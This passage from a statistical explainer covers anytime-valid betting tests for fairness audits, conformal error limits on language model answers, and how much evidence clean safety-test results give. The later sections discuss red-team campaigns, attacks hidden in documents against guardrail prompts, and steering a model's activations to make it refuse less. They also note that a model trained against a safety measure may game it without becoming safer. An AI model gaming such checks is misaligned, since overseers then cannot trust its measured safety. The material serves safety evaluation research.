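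One correction is to divide the 5 percent among the looks, with 2.5 percent for the first, 1.25 percent for the second, and half the previous level for each later one. This works however long the audit lasts, but by the tenth look the level is 0.005 percent, and the test will detect only the most obvious gaps.

### A bet against equal treatment

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, propose a test that allows an auditor to look after every decision. Imagine a gambler who suspects that a tool favours group A over group B. She starts with 1 dollar. For each pair of applicants, one from each group, she chooses a stake λ before seeing the decisions. Her wealth is then multiplied by

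1 + λ · (A's result − B's result)

where a result is 1 if the tool advances the applicant and 0 if it doesn't. With a stake of 0.4, her wealth grows by 40 percent when the tool advances only A, shrinks by 40 percent when it advances only B, and otherwise stays the same.

| Pair | Applicant from A | Applicant from B | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | advanced | rejected | 1.4 | 1.40 |
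| 2 | advanced | advanced | 1.0 | 1.40 |
| 3 | advanced | rejected | 1.4 | 1.96 |
| 4 | rejected | advanced | 0.6 | 1.18 |
| 5 | advanced | rejected | 1.4 | 1.65 |

If both groups have the same selection rate, gains and losses are equally likely, so the auditor's expected wealth stays at 1 dollar. By Ville's inequality, published in 1939, the probability that her wealth ever reaches 1/α dollars is then at most α, for any α. For α = 0.05, she can reject equal treatment as soon as her wealth reaches 20 dollars.

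To see why, suppose that many gamblers play the fair game and each stops when they reach 20 dollars. If more than 1 in 20 of them got there, their money alone would bring the average above 1 dollar, which can't happen in a fair game. This argument doesn't depend on how many times the auditor checks the results, so the test is "anytime-valid", meaning the auditor may check constantly, stop early or continue for another year.

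In the example, the gambler passes 20 dollars once the tool has favoured A in 26 pairs and B in 11, which brings her to 22.9 dollars. If the tool advances 50 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B, she needs about 73 pairs on average to reach 20 dollars. She needs about 300 if the rates are 50 and 40 percent, and about 3,300 if they are 50 and 47 percent. These figures assume that she knows the best stake in advance. Chugg and colleagues start with a stake of zero and adjust it automatically after each pair, which needs more pairs but also works if the tool favours B.

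The gambler's wealth is an e-value, a non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. E-values are easy to combine. If two auditors studied separate applicants and got 30 and 4, they can multiply the results to get 120. If their applicants overlapped, they can still average the results to get 17, which isn't enough to reject the hypothesis.

### Tests on credit, census and insurance data

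The team compared betting with permutation tests, which shuffle the group labels many times to see how often chance alone produces a gap as large as the one observed. They trained models on three data sets. A model that predicted credit card default had a gap of 3.4 percentage points between people with and without a university education. A model that predicted who has public health insurance had a gap of 9 points between people with and without sight problems. The third model, trained on synthetic health insurance data, predicted a non-payment risk of 23.5 percent for men and 17.4 percent for women.

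Repeating the permutation test on successive batches without a correction produced far too many false alarms. It occasionally found a real gap sooner than betting, but only at settings where it also raised a false alarm more than half the time. Halving the significance level at each batch reduced the false alarms but made the test slower than betting. At any false-alarm rate, betting almost always found the gap first.

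In another experiment, the census model treated the groups equally for 400 steps before the team replaced it with the unequal one. All the tests took longer to detect the gap, but betting was still faster than the corrected permutation test. Some of the corrected tests also exceeded the 10 percent limit on false alarms, because a permutation test assumes exchangeability and the model had changed. Betting assumes only that the two groups have equal average results at each step, so the averages can change over time as long as they stay equal.

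Uneven sampling slowed the test but didn't invalidate it. In the insurance data, the team drew up to 70 percent of people from one region and corrected for this with importance weights. The betting test still detected the gap sooner than permutation tests run on evenly sampled data.

The betting test is useful for monitoring a deployed model, but it may miss a gap that appears for a few weeks and closes again. A long fair period can also slow the detection of a later gap, and the team's proof allows for a delay as long as the fair period. An auditor could start a new bet every year, but ten yearly bets at the 5 percent level have a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Statisticians have applied related betting methods to audits of elections and financial records, where auditors also want to stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

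### Which gap to test

An auditor can use betting to test any fairness measure that compares two averages, but somebody has to choose the measure. The New York ratio measures statistical parity, which means equal selection rates across groups. Equality of opportunity compares only qualified people. For example, it could require a lender to approve the same share of the people in each group who would repay.

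Equality of opportunity and the four-fifths rule can conflict. Suppose 60 percent of applicants in group A and 40 percent in group B would repay a loan, and a lender predicts perfectly who will repay and approves exactly those people. Equality of opportunity holds because everyone who would repay is approved in both groups. But the ratio of approval rates is 0.67, below the 0.8 that the four-fifths rule requires. With more data, an auditor can estimate both gaps more precisely but still can't determine which one matters.

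The auditor has to name the groups, as with coverage by group in medical diagnosis. To test for exact equality among 14 groups, the auditor only needs to compare each group with the next, which takes 13 bets. To keep the overall false-alarm risk at 5 percent, each bet must reach 13/0.05 = 260 dollars. Because wealth grows exponentially, this takes less than twice as long as reaching 20 dollars, the threshold for a single bet. If small gaps are acceptable, the auditor has to compare all 91 pairs, because 13 gaps of 2 points between neighbours could add up to 26 points between the first group and the last.

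The smallest group determines how long the audit takes. In the city's example, one applicant in 151 is a Native American woman, so collecting the 73 pairs needed to find even a 20-point gap would take about 11,000 applicants. The auditor can save some time by comparing each of these women with the average of all the white men who applied between the previous woman and her.

### People the lender turned down

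A lender learns whether someone repays only if it grants the loan. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, A and B. The lender approves 700 from group A, of whom 630 repay, and 500 from group B, of whom 450 repay. The repayment rate is 90 percent in both groups, but this doesn't establish equality of opportunity, which also depends on how many of the rejected applicants would have repaid.

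If 150 of the 300 rejected applicants from group A would have repaid, the lender approved 630 of 780 good borrowers, or 81 percent. For group B, the figure is 90 percent if 50 of the 500 rejected applicants would have repaid, and 53 percent if 400 would have, so the lender's records are consistent with a gap in either direction.

The credit data in the betting experiments have the same limitation, since they cover only people who already had a credit card. Reweighting can't fix this, because the rejected applicants never appear in the data. A lender could include some of them by approving, say, 1 in 50 of the applicants it would normally reject, chosen at random. Each would represent 50 rejected applicants, so the gambler would have to make smaller bets and wait longer for evidence. The lender would also lose money on some of the loans.

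### When the company supplies the data

Ville's inequality allows an auditor to stop whenever she likes, but its guarantee doesn't cover a company choosing which decisions she sees. Under the New York rules, an employer can limit the data to one region or period if the audit includes the reason. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules also let the auditor decide how to access the tool and what evidence to collect.

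Suppose a tool selects 50 percent of one group and 37.5 percent of another, so the true ratio of their selection rates is 0.75. If 100 people from the second group apply each quarter, the ratio for a given quarter reaches 0.8 about a third of the time. A company that picks the best of eight quarters can report a ratio of at least 0.8 about 96 percent of the time without falsifying any records.

An agency could prevent this by setting the start date and the rule for including applicants in advance, and by collecting each decision when the employer makes it. It would still have to check the log against the original applications, since a betting test on false records gives a false result. Chugg and colleagues warn that a poorly designed audit may certify a system as fair while hiding problems with the source of the data.

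### Certifying that the gap is small

If the gambler hasn't reached $20, the auditor hasn't shown that the tool treats people equally. After 10 pairs, a gambler betting against a tool with a 20-point gap typically has only about $1.50. A company could therefore get a clean result just by supplying little data.

To certify a tool, the auditor has to make inequality the hypothesis that the data must refute. She first chooses a tolerance ε, such as 5 percentage points, and then places two bets, with positive stakes and these multipliers:

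1 + λ · (ε − (A's result − B's result))

1 + λ · (ε + (A's result − B's result))

The first is a bet against the claim that A's selection rate exceeds B's by at least ε, and the second against the same claim with the groups reversed. If both bets reach 20 dollars, the auditor can state with 95 percent confidence that the gap is below ε in either direction. She doesn't need to divide the 5 percent between them, because the certificate requires both bets to succeed. (Chugg and colleagues also describe a test with a tolerance, but theirs detects gaps larger than ε.)

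Showing that the gap in selection rates is within a tolerance takes much more data than finding a large gap. If both groups have a selection rate of 50 percent, each bet needs about 1,200 pairs on average for a tolerance of 5 percentage points, and about 7,500 for 2 points. If the true gap is 4 points and the tolerance is 5, the harder of the two bets needs about 30,000 pairs.

An auditor can certify the four-fifths ratio in the same way, using the multiplier

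1 + λ · (B's result − 0.8 · A's result)

If B's selection rate is at most 0.8 times A's, the gambler can't expect to gain, so reaching 20 dollars supports a ratio above 0.8. When both selection rates are 50 percent, reaching 20 dollars takes about 245 pairs. Getting that many pairs for the Native American women in the city's example would require about 37,000 applicants, and the table has 2,571.

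If the vendor changes the tool during the test, reaching 20 dollars shows only that the ratio was above 0.8 at some point, possibly before the change.

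## Error limits on the answers of a language model

Suppose a language model answers 1,000 questions and gets 300 wrong. If a program withholds the 400 answers that look least reliable, and 250 of those are wrong, users receive 600 answers with 50 errors, an error rate of about 8 percent. Withholding answers makes the ones users receive more reliable without making the model more accurate. The statistical problem is to decide how many answers to withhold so that the error rate on future questions also stays below a limit.

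### Removing doubtful claims

Long answers often mix true and false statements, so withholding a whole answer discards many true ones. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) removes individual claims instead. The method needs a calibration set of questions for which people have checked every claim in the model's answers.

1. The model, in their case OpenAI's GPT-4, answers a question and then splits its answer into separate claims.
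2. It answers the same question five more times. A claim's score is the number of extra answers that contain it.
3. For each calibration question, a program finds the lowest threshold that removes every false claim. If the highest-scoring false claim appears in three of the extra answers, the threshold has to be above three.
4. The program sorts these thresholds and takes the one at rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, as for diagnostic prediction sets.
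5. In each new answer, it removes the claims that score below this threshold, and GPT-4 joins the rest into a text.

A new answer then contains no false claim with probability at least 1−α, if the new question and the calibration questions are exchangeable. This follows from the same rank argument as for those sets.

| Task | Answers without a false claim, before | After | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
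| Short biographies | about 25% | about 80% | about half |
| Questions typed into Google | 78% | 93% | about three-quarters |
| Competition mathematics | about 75% | about 90% | about 90% |

These figures come from only 50 questions per task. Mohri and Hashimoto checked the guarantee by splitting the 50 questions at random into calibration and test halves 1,000 times, and on average the results closely matched the targets. But a developer calibrates only once, and with 25 calibration questions and a target of 80 percent, there is about a 1 in 11 chance that the chosen threshold leaves fewer than 70 percent of future answers free of false claims.

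### Limits on other kinds of loss

Under this guarantee, a biography with one wrong date counts as a failure just like one that is invented throughout. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method to losses of different sizes, such as the share of a tumour that a program fails to mark. Let Lᵢ(λ) be the loss on calibration case i at threshold λ, and B the largest possible loss. The method picks the least strict threshold for which

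(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

This amounts to adding one imaginary case with the worst possible loss. With 99 calibration cases, losses between 0 and 1, and a limit of 10 percent, the calibration losses can total at most 9.

The limit applies to the average over both calibration sets and new cases. In a test on images of gut polyps, with the limit set at 10 percent, the program missed an average of 9.87 percent of the polyp area over 1,000 random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were roughly normally distributed, about 45 percent of the splits exceeded the limit, although part of that is due to noise in the test images.

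The method also requires that a stricter threshold never increases the loss. This rules out the measure that users probably care about most, the share of wrong answers among those they receive. If a stricter threshold removes one correct answer from a group of ten that includes one error, the error rate rises from 1 in 10 to 1 in 9. The share of all questions that get a wrong answer never rises with a stricter threshold, but it is a much weaker measure. A system that answers only 200 of 1,000 questions and gets half of those wrong meets a 10 percent limit on it.

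Without this condition, the true average loss can come arbitrarily close to the worst possible value. Researchers have since found substitutes for it. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) relies on the chosen threshold staying stable when the data change slightly, and *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) requires a calibration set that is large relative to the number of candidate thresholds.

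### Trying many thresholds

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates et al., 2021) had already proposed a method that avoids both problems. It works for any bounded loss and keeps the chance of choosing a threshold whose true error rate exceeds α to at most δ. The developer lists the candidate thresholds in advance, tests the hypothesis that each one's error rate exceeds α, and may use any threshold for which the test rejects that hypothesis. The method requires independent calibration cases.

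Trying many thresholds raises the chance of a false certificate, just as testing many versions of a model does. Neighbouring thresholds let through mostly the same answers, so the chance grows more slowly than it would for unrelated tests, but the developer still has to correct for it.

The Bonferroni correction divides δ among the thresholds. With one threshold, a 10 percent error limit at 90 percent confidence requires 22 answers without an error. With 200 thresholds, each requires 73 such answers.

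Fixed-sequence testing, also used for retrained models, avoids this problem. The developer tests the strictest threshold first, moves to laxer ones until one fails, and uses the last one that passed. The procedure can certify a threshold that is too lax only if the first such threshold in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. The main risk is that an unlucky result on the first test leaves the developer with no certificate.

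### Which limits can be met?

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) measured how often such a search succeeds. The study used six open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, eight datasets covering four tasks, and up to six confidence scores. These scores included the probabilities the model assigns to its own words and the share of ten sampled answers that match its main answer. With error limits of 5, 10, 15 and 20 percent, there were 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and limit. Despite the paper's title, the guarantee is of the *Learn then Test* kind, with 90 percent confidence.

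Kotte compared Hoeffding's inequality with two bounds that are tighter when the losses vary little. One is the empirical Bernstein bound, which uses the observed variance, and the other comes from a betting test like the one for hiring audits.

| Task | Average error rate | Least that any method must withhold for a 10% limit | Combinations | Certified by Hoeffding | By Bernstein | By betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
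| Finding names in text | 46% | 40% | 324 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Factual questions | 62% | 58% | 160 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 42% | 36% | 144 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Filling in data fields | 3% | 0% | 88 | 47 | 65 | 72 |
| All | | | 716 | 51 | 72 | 80 |

(The error rates and minimum shares are averages over the five smaller models.)

About 90 percent of the certificates came from one task, copying facts from a document into JSON, a standard data format. The models were accurate enough at this task to meet most of the limits without withholding any answers. Kotte notes that the documents followed templates, so real ones may be harder.

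The choice of bound also mattered for this task. With 360 calibration documents, Hoeffding's inequality adds about 6.5 percentage points to the observed error rate, which is too much to certify a 5 percent limit even for a perfect model. The Bernstein bound adds only about 2 points if the model makes no errors on those documents. A sharper bound that the *Learn then Test* paper uses would have raised the number of certificates to 94.

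Over five random splits, only 1 of the 409 certificates from the betting test went to a system that exceeded its error limit on separate test data.

The other three tasks failed mainly because the models made too many errors. Let μ be the error rate when the model answers everything. The best possible filter withholds only wrong answers, so if it withholds a share a of all answers, the remaining error rate is (μ − a)/(1 − a). Keeping this at or below α requires

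a ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α)

On a set of trivia questions, the smaller models were wrong 44 percent of the time on average. To limit errors to 10 percent of the answers given, even a perfect filter would have to withhold 38 percent of the models' answers. No choice of threshold or bound, and no amount of calibration data, can meet that limit while withholding fewer.

Real filters have to withhold more answers because their scores rank some wrong answers above correct ones. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) gives the extreme case of a model that is wrong 10 percent of the time and assigns the same score to every answer. Any threshold then accepts all the answers or none, so the only way to meet a limit below 10 percent is to withhold every answer.

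The scores in Kotte's study were often not much better than chance at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. On multiple-choice science questions, the best score ranked a random correct answer above a random wrong one about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. On the trivia questions, the score based on agreement between sampled answers did so 82 percent of the time. Combining several scores improved the ranking slightly but produced no additional certificates.

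A more accurate model helps more than a better bound. Within one family of models, the error rate on the trivia questions fell from 55 percent with 3 billion parameters to 27 percent with 72 billion, which lowers the floor from 50 to 19 percent. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so the low success rates don't apply to the much stronger models now available. The floor formula still applies to these newer models, and a developer can check it with a few hundred labelled answers before building a filter.

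### Choosing one prompt from many

The correction for multiple tests also applies when the candidates are different versions of a component. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau et al., 2026) studies guardrails, filters that block attacks on an AI system. Its guardrail is a general-purpose language model with a prompt that tells it what to block. Many commercial models don't provide numerical scores, so the developer has no threshold to adjust and can only rewrite the prompt.

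In the simpler method, an optimiser writes 20 prompts using only training data. The method then tests all 20 on the same held-out attacks and calculates an upper limit on each prompt's miss rate, using the Clopper-Pearson bound with a Bonferroni correction. Because the 20 limits hold simultaneously, the developer can pick whichever certified prompt blocks the fewest harmless messages without invalidating its certificate. To certify a miss rate of at most 10 percent at 90 percent confidence, a prompt must be tested on at least 51 attacks without a miss, compared with 22 if there were no correction.

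This method certified no prompt in 4 of 12 combinations of model, dataset and limit. The second method keeps rewriting prompts in response to the certification results, which would normally invalidate the test. To keep the test valid, it accesses the held-out attacks only through a version of the reusable holdout, applied to upper bounds on the miss rate instead of average scores.

The adaptive search found a certifiable prompt in all 12 combinations, but its prompt was sometimes worse than the best certified prompt from the fixed 20. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, a 10 percent limit, and attacks hidden in documents, the adaptive search's prompt let through 58 percent of harmless messages, compared with 84 percent for the one from the fixed 20. On separate test data, every certified prompt stayed within its limit.

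Those limits allowed 10, 20 and 30 percent of randomly drawn attacks to be missed. An attacker can try again, so Jawad and colleagues let a simulated one send up to 100 variations of each attack. The prompt that the adaptive search had certified at 10 percent still missed at most 7 percent, while a prompt from an ordinary optimiser missed 80 percent. This is encouraging, but the certificate doesn't cover repeated attempts, and a different method of attack could succeed more often.

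### Labels from another model

All these guarantees depend on knowing which answers are wrong. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled the claims themselves after finding extensive errors in earlier labels by paid online workers. Developers with thousands of answers often use another language model to label them instead, and the guarantee then limits how many answers that model labels wrong. Suppose it labels every correct answer correct, but also a third of the wrong ones. A system that meets a 10 percent limit by these labels has a true error rate of up to 15 percent, and more calibration data labelled the same way won't reveal the difference.

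Random labelling mistakes are less dangerous. If 5 percent of answers are wrong and a tenth of the labels are flipped at random, the measured error rate is 14 percent, so the filter becomes too strict. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) reports that flipping 10 percent of the labels cut the share of questions answered from 85 to 8.5 percent, while the error rate stayed within the limit. *IntroConformal* (2026) and *SCOPE* (2026) report the same pattern. But a labelling model trained on similar text to the model under test will tend to mark the same false answers as correct, and those mistakes aren't random.

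The best way to account for errors by the model that labels the answers is to certify that model too. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) calibrates such a model on human labels to bound the error rate of its verdicts. When the model is uncertain, it searches the web, and if it is still uncertain, it passes the case to a person. If its verdicts are wrong for at most 3 percent of the answers that users would receive, and it marks at most 7 percent of those answers as wrong, their true error rate is at most 10 percent. Establishing the 3 percent limit with 95 percent confidence requires at least 99 verdicts that people have checked and found correct. This is far less work than labelling every answer by hand, but it still requires human labels.

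### Questions unlike the calibration set

Both users' questions and the models that answer them change. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, calibrated the claim filter on answers from GPT-4 and then applied it to answers from a smaller model. The share of answers without false claims could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. It also dropped sharply when they replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. Adding enough such false claims to the calibration set restored the guarantee but left many more answers empty.

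Kotte applied thresholds set on one dataset to another, for example from trivia questions to Google searches. The error rate exceeded the 10 percent limit in 14 of 16 tests, and in the other two the system answered almost no questions. Giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new questions, as in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023), can help when the change between datasets is milder. This weighting can't help when the model is wrong on at least 40 percent of the new questions, as it was in all 16 tests, because the floor still applies.

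A developer can instead keep testing during use. Kotte tried an anytime-valid monitor that gives answers only at thresholds where the evidence so far supports the error limit. It never exceeded the limit in the 16 cases, but only because it withheld every answer. On easier streams of questions, it answered between 65 and 97 percent. The monitor needs the correct answer to every question, including those it declined. If it receives correct answers only for the questions it answers, it can't detect that a type of question has become unsafe without first answering some of those questions wrongly. Having people label a random sample of all incoming questions takes less work, but makes the monitor slower to react.

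### Conversations

In a conversation, each question depends on the answers before it, so the tenth question isn't exchangeable with a set of opening questions. Errors also accumulate, so with a 5 percent error rate per answer, a conversation of ten answers contains at least one error 40 percent of the time if the errors are independent, and up to 50 percent if they aren't.

Messages within a conversation aren't exchangeable, but different users' conversations can be, so a developer can treat each conversation as a single case that fails if any answer in it is wrong. Users react to what the filter leaves out, so the developer has to collect the calibration conversations with the filter running, and a different threshold would have led to different conversations. It is safest to fix the filter's threshold first and then test it on new conversations. Showing with 95 percent confidence that at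 most 5 percent of conversations contain an error takes 59 conversations without one, and a person has to check every answer in them.

Mohandas avoids the need for similar prompts by testing each prompt separately. The program generates many answers to the same prompt, checks them, classifies the prompt as feasible, infeasible or undecided, and answers only feasible prompts. The prompt could include the conversation so far. But certifying a 5 percent error limit at 95 percent confidence takes about 1,200 answers without an error, according to the paper's formula. The method also needs an automatic checker, and a checker that can reliably judge 1,200 answers could instead judge the one the user will receive.

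### True answers that say little

An empty answer contains no false claims, so a filter can meet any error limit by deleting everything. It can also keep some correct claims but delete the answer to the question. In an example from Mohri and Hashimoto, GPT-4 had to add three powers of the imaginary unit i and got one of them wrong, which made the total wrong too. The filter removed both errors, leaving two correct steps and no final answer. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) points out that their method scores each claim independently, which suits a list of facts about a person better than a chain of reasoning.

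Chen and colleagues found that usefulness fell as the target rose. They propose reporting how many answers still contain any claims, and how many contain enough correct information to answer the question. Mohri and Hashimoto would reply that most of their biographies lost about half their claims but were still informative. That defence is fair for biographies, where a partial answer has some value, but it doesn't apply to questions that ask for a single number.

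*Learn then Test* can enforce several limits at once, so a developer can also certify usefulness. One limit might allow at most 10 percent of the answers given to be wrong, and another might allow at most 30 percent of questions to go without a useful answer. An empty answer then counts toward the second limit. If no threshold passes both tests, either the model isn't good enough for the task or the calibration set is too small to show that it is.

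## Safety tests of language models that find no failure

A developer calibrating a filter for wrong answers has plenty of wrong answers to use, but safety testers often find no failures. A model may refuse all of several hundred harmful requests, and its developer then has to decide what claims that result supports.

AdvBench, one of the most cited sets for such tests, contains 520 harmful requests. Kaur calculates that if a model refuses all 520, the upper limit on its harm rate is 0.57 percent at 95 percent confidence, or about one harmful output in 174. The developer can claim this limit if the requests are independent and resemble those the model will get in use.

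The developer may not claim that harm is much rarer than this. The table gives the chance that a model with a given true harm rate produces no harmful output in the test, which Kaur calls the false-certification probability.

| True harm rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 12% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
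| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 81% | 37% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. Many prompts in such suites also share a template with others. If the 520 prompts were in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 between results within a family, they would give about as much information as 153 independent prompts, and the upper limit would rise to roughly 2 percent.

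### When a clean result is strong evidence

Kaur measures the strength of a test result with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result is under two hypotheses. Suppose a developer says that a new model has half the harm rate of the old one. The new model's rate is then either p, as before, or p/2. For n prompts without a harmful output, the ratio is

Λ = ((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))ⁿ

The odds of the higher rate after the test are its odds before the test multiplied by Λ. With 520 prompts and p = 1 in 100, Λ is 0.07, so someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test would now give the higher one a probability of 7 percent. With p = 1 in 1,000, Λ is 0.77, and the probability falls only from 50 to 44 percent.

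A model with a harm rate of 1 in 100 would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, so seeing none would be surprising. At 1 in 1,000, the expected number is about 0.5, and a clean result is the most likely outcome under both hypotheses. Choosing a more extreme alternative doesn't help much. Even if the alternative is a perfectly safe model, Λ is (1 − p)ⁿ, or 0.59, which is the false-certification probability.

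Kaur uses this to answer critics who think safety benchmarks are close to worthless. With 520 prompts, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful output if the higher rate is above about 1 in 750. If it is 1 in 100, even a test with one harmful output favours the lower rate, because the higher one would have produced several. For rarer harms, a single harmful output is the stronger evidence. At 1 in 10,000, it nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate, while a clean result lowers them by less than 3 percent.

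The required Λ depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the two hypotheses are equally likely at the start, Λ must be no more than 1/100. That takes 915 prompts without a failure for a rate of 1 in 100, 9,204 for 1 in 1,000 and 92,097 for 1 in 10,000. The developer and the regulator still have to agree on how bad each mistake would be and on the starting odds, which may be harder than collecting the prompts.

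Developers often want to show that a new model is safer than its predecessor by testing both. This takes more data than putting an upper bound on one model's harm rate. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each model. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance of detecting that drop is 23 percent.

Skilled attackers can get more evidence from fewer trials. In Kaur's illustration, a red-team campaign, in which experts try to make a model misbehave, succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. The same drop would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If the campaign also succeeds against 85 percent of acceptable models, its failure lowers the odds by only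 a third. A campaign counts as one trial however many prompts it contains, because each prompt builds on the answers to earlier ones.

### One in a million at 100 million queries a day

A model with a harm rate of one in a million has a 99.95 percent chance of passing a 520-prompt test. At 100 million queries a day, it produces about 100 harmful outputs daily. A rate of one in 100 million would still mean an average of one harmful output a day, and showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than that takes about 300 million prompts without a harmful output, or three days of traffic.

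These numbers apply to prompts drawn at random from all use. Testing only harmful requests is more efficient, for the same reason as testing an aircraft component only on the inputs that a proof doesn't cover. If 1 query in 1,000 is a harmful request and the others never lead to harm, about 3,000 harmful requests without a failure bound the overall failure rate at one in a million. Unlike in the aircraft case, however, no proof shows that the other queries never lead to harm.

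The test requests must also resemble real ones. Kaur compared the wording of AdvBench and HarmBench, another widely used set, with 9,089 queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the users' queries. This is a problem for claims about ordinary use, but it doesn't show that the prompts differ from real attacks. Checking that would require a large public collection of attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

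A model can also answer the same prompt in different ways, because it chooses its words partly at random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

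Another model judged the answers, and there were so many that even rare mistakes could affect the result. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000 would produce a figure of 63 percent even if every answer were harmless. The result for Olmo suggests that the judge makes fewer such mistakes, at least on Olmo's answers, of which it can't have wrongly flagged more than about 1 in 50,000.

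To estimate these small probabilities with fewer answers, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, the method that makes crashes frequent in simulated traffic. They changed the model's internal activations so that it refused less often, sampled answers from this altered version, and reweighted the harmful ones. About 500 sampled answers were enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000, 10 to 20 times fewer than plain sampling needs.

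The result is an estimate, not a bound. As in the traffic simulations, it will usually be too low if the altered model hardly ever produces some kind of failure that the original does. The method also requires access to the model's weights and covers only one wording of one request. Rewording a request without trying to trick the model could change the probability enormously. In one case, the probability for Phi-4 rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

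Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, also estimate the probability of a rare event, but they sample only from the original model. As they sample, they keep moving the sampling budget to the partly written answers that look most likely to end in that event.

### Forecasting from the worst prompts

A prompt that has never produced a harmful answer may still have come close, and a tester can use how close it came to estimate the risk from prompts outside the test set. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts how dangerous the worst prompt in a large deployment will be from the worst prompts in a small test. The method has four steps.

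1. For each test prompt, measure the probability p that the model gives the harmful answer.
2. Turn it into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above it.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1 in n, where n is the number of prompts expected in use.

The straight line means that each tenfold increase in prompts shrinks the logarithm of the worst probability by the same factor. In an invented example, the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 1 in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has 1 in 10,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. Shrinking it by a third again gives −2.7, so the forecast for the worst of 10,000 prompts is about 1 in 460. For the worst of 100,000 prompts, the forecast is about 1 in 60.

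Jones and his co-authors, most of them at Anthropic, tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which a tester can calculate without sampling any answers. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest such probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Across all their combinations of test size, deployment size and model, the figure was 72 percent.

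The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28 percent that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by an average factor of about 3,000 or more. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, so a developer can't use them as 95 percent upper bounds. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes scoring such methods with a penalty that can be higher for underestimates than for overestimates, which makes sense when an underestimate leads to an unsafe release.

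The forecast assumes that the test prompts and the prompts in use come from the same distribution, but it can be too low even when they do. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested it on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that the model's reply starts with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, the forecast from 250 prompts for the worst of 2,050 prompts was too low by a factor of about 60.

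They explain that a kind of prompt can be too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear in use. In one of their experiments, optimised attacks made up 0.32 percent of prompts. A test set of 44 prompts contained no attacks about 87 percent of the time, while a deployment of 891 prompts contained at least one about 94 percent of the time. When the test set contains no attacks, the fitted line describes only the ordinary prompts. Every fitted curve has this weakness, including the one RoMA uses for disturbed images.

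Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model until its worst results fall on the line, instead of changing the forecast. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 on passwords it hadn't trained on. It also lowered the highest probability of a leak. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

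Training a model against a safety measure can make the measure less trustworthy, because the model may learn to score well without becoming safer. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling longer replies, since the trained model might only have moved the leak beyond the first word. They found no leaks in 8,064 replies. The method needs examples of the rare prompts during training, so it can't protect against a kind of attack the developer has never seen.

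### How many answers before an unsafe one?

*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for predicting a lower bound on how many answers a model will give to a prompt before the first unsafe one. This works as an upper bound on the risk. For 90 percent of new prompts, the first unsafe answer should come no earlier than the lower bound.

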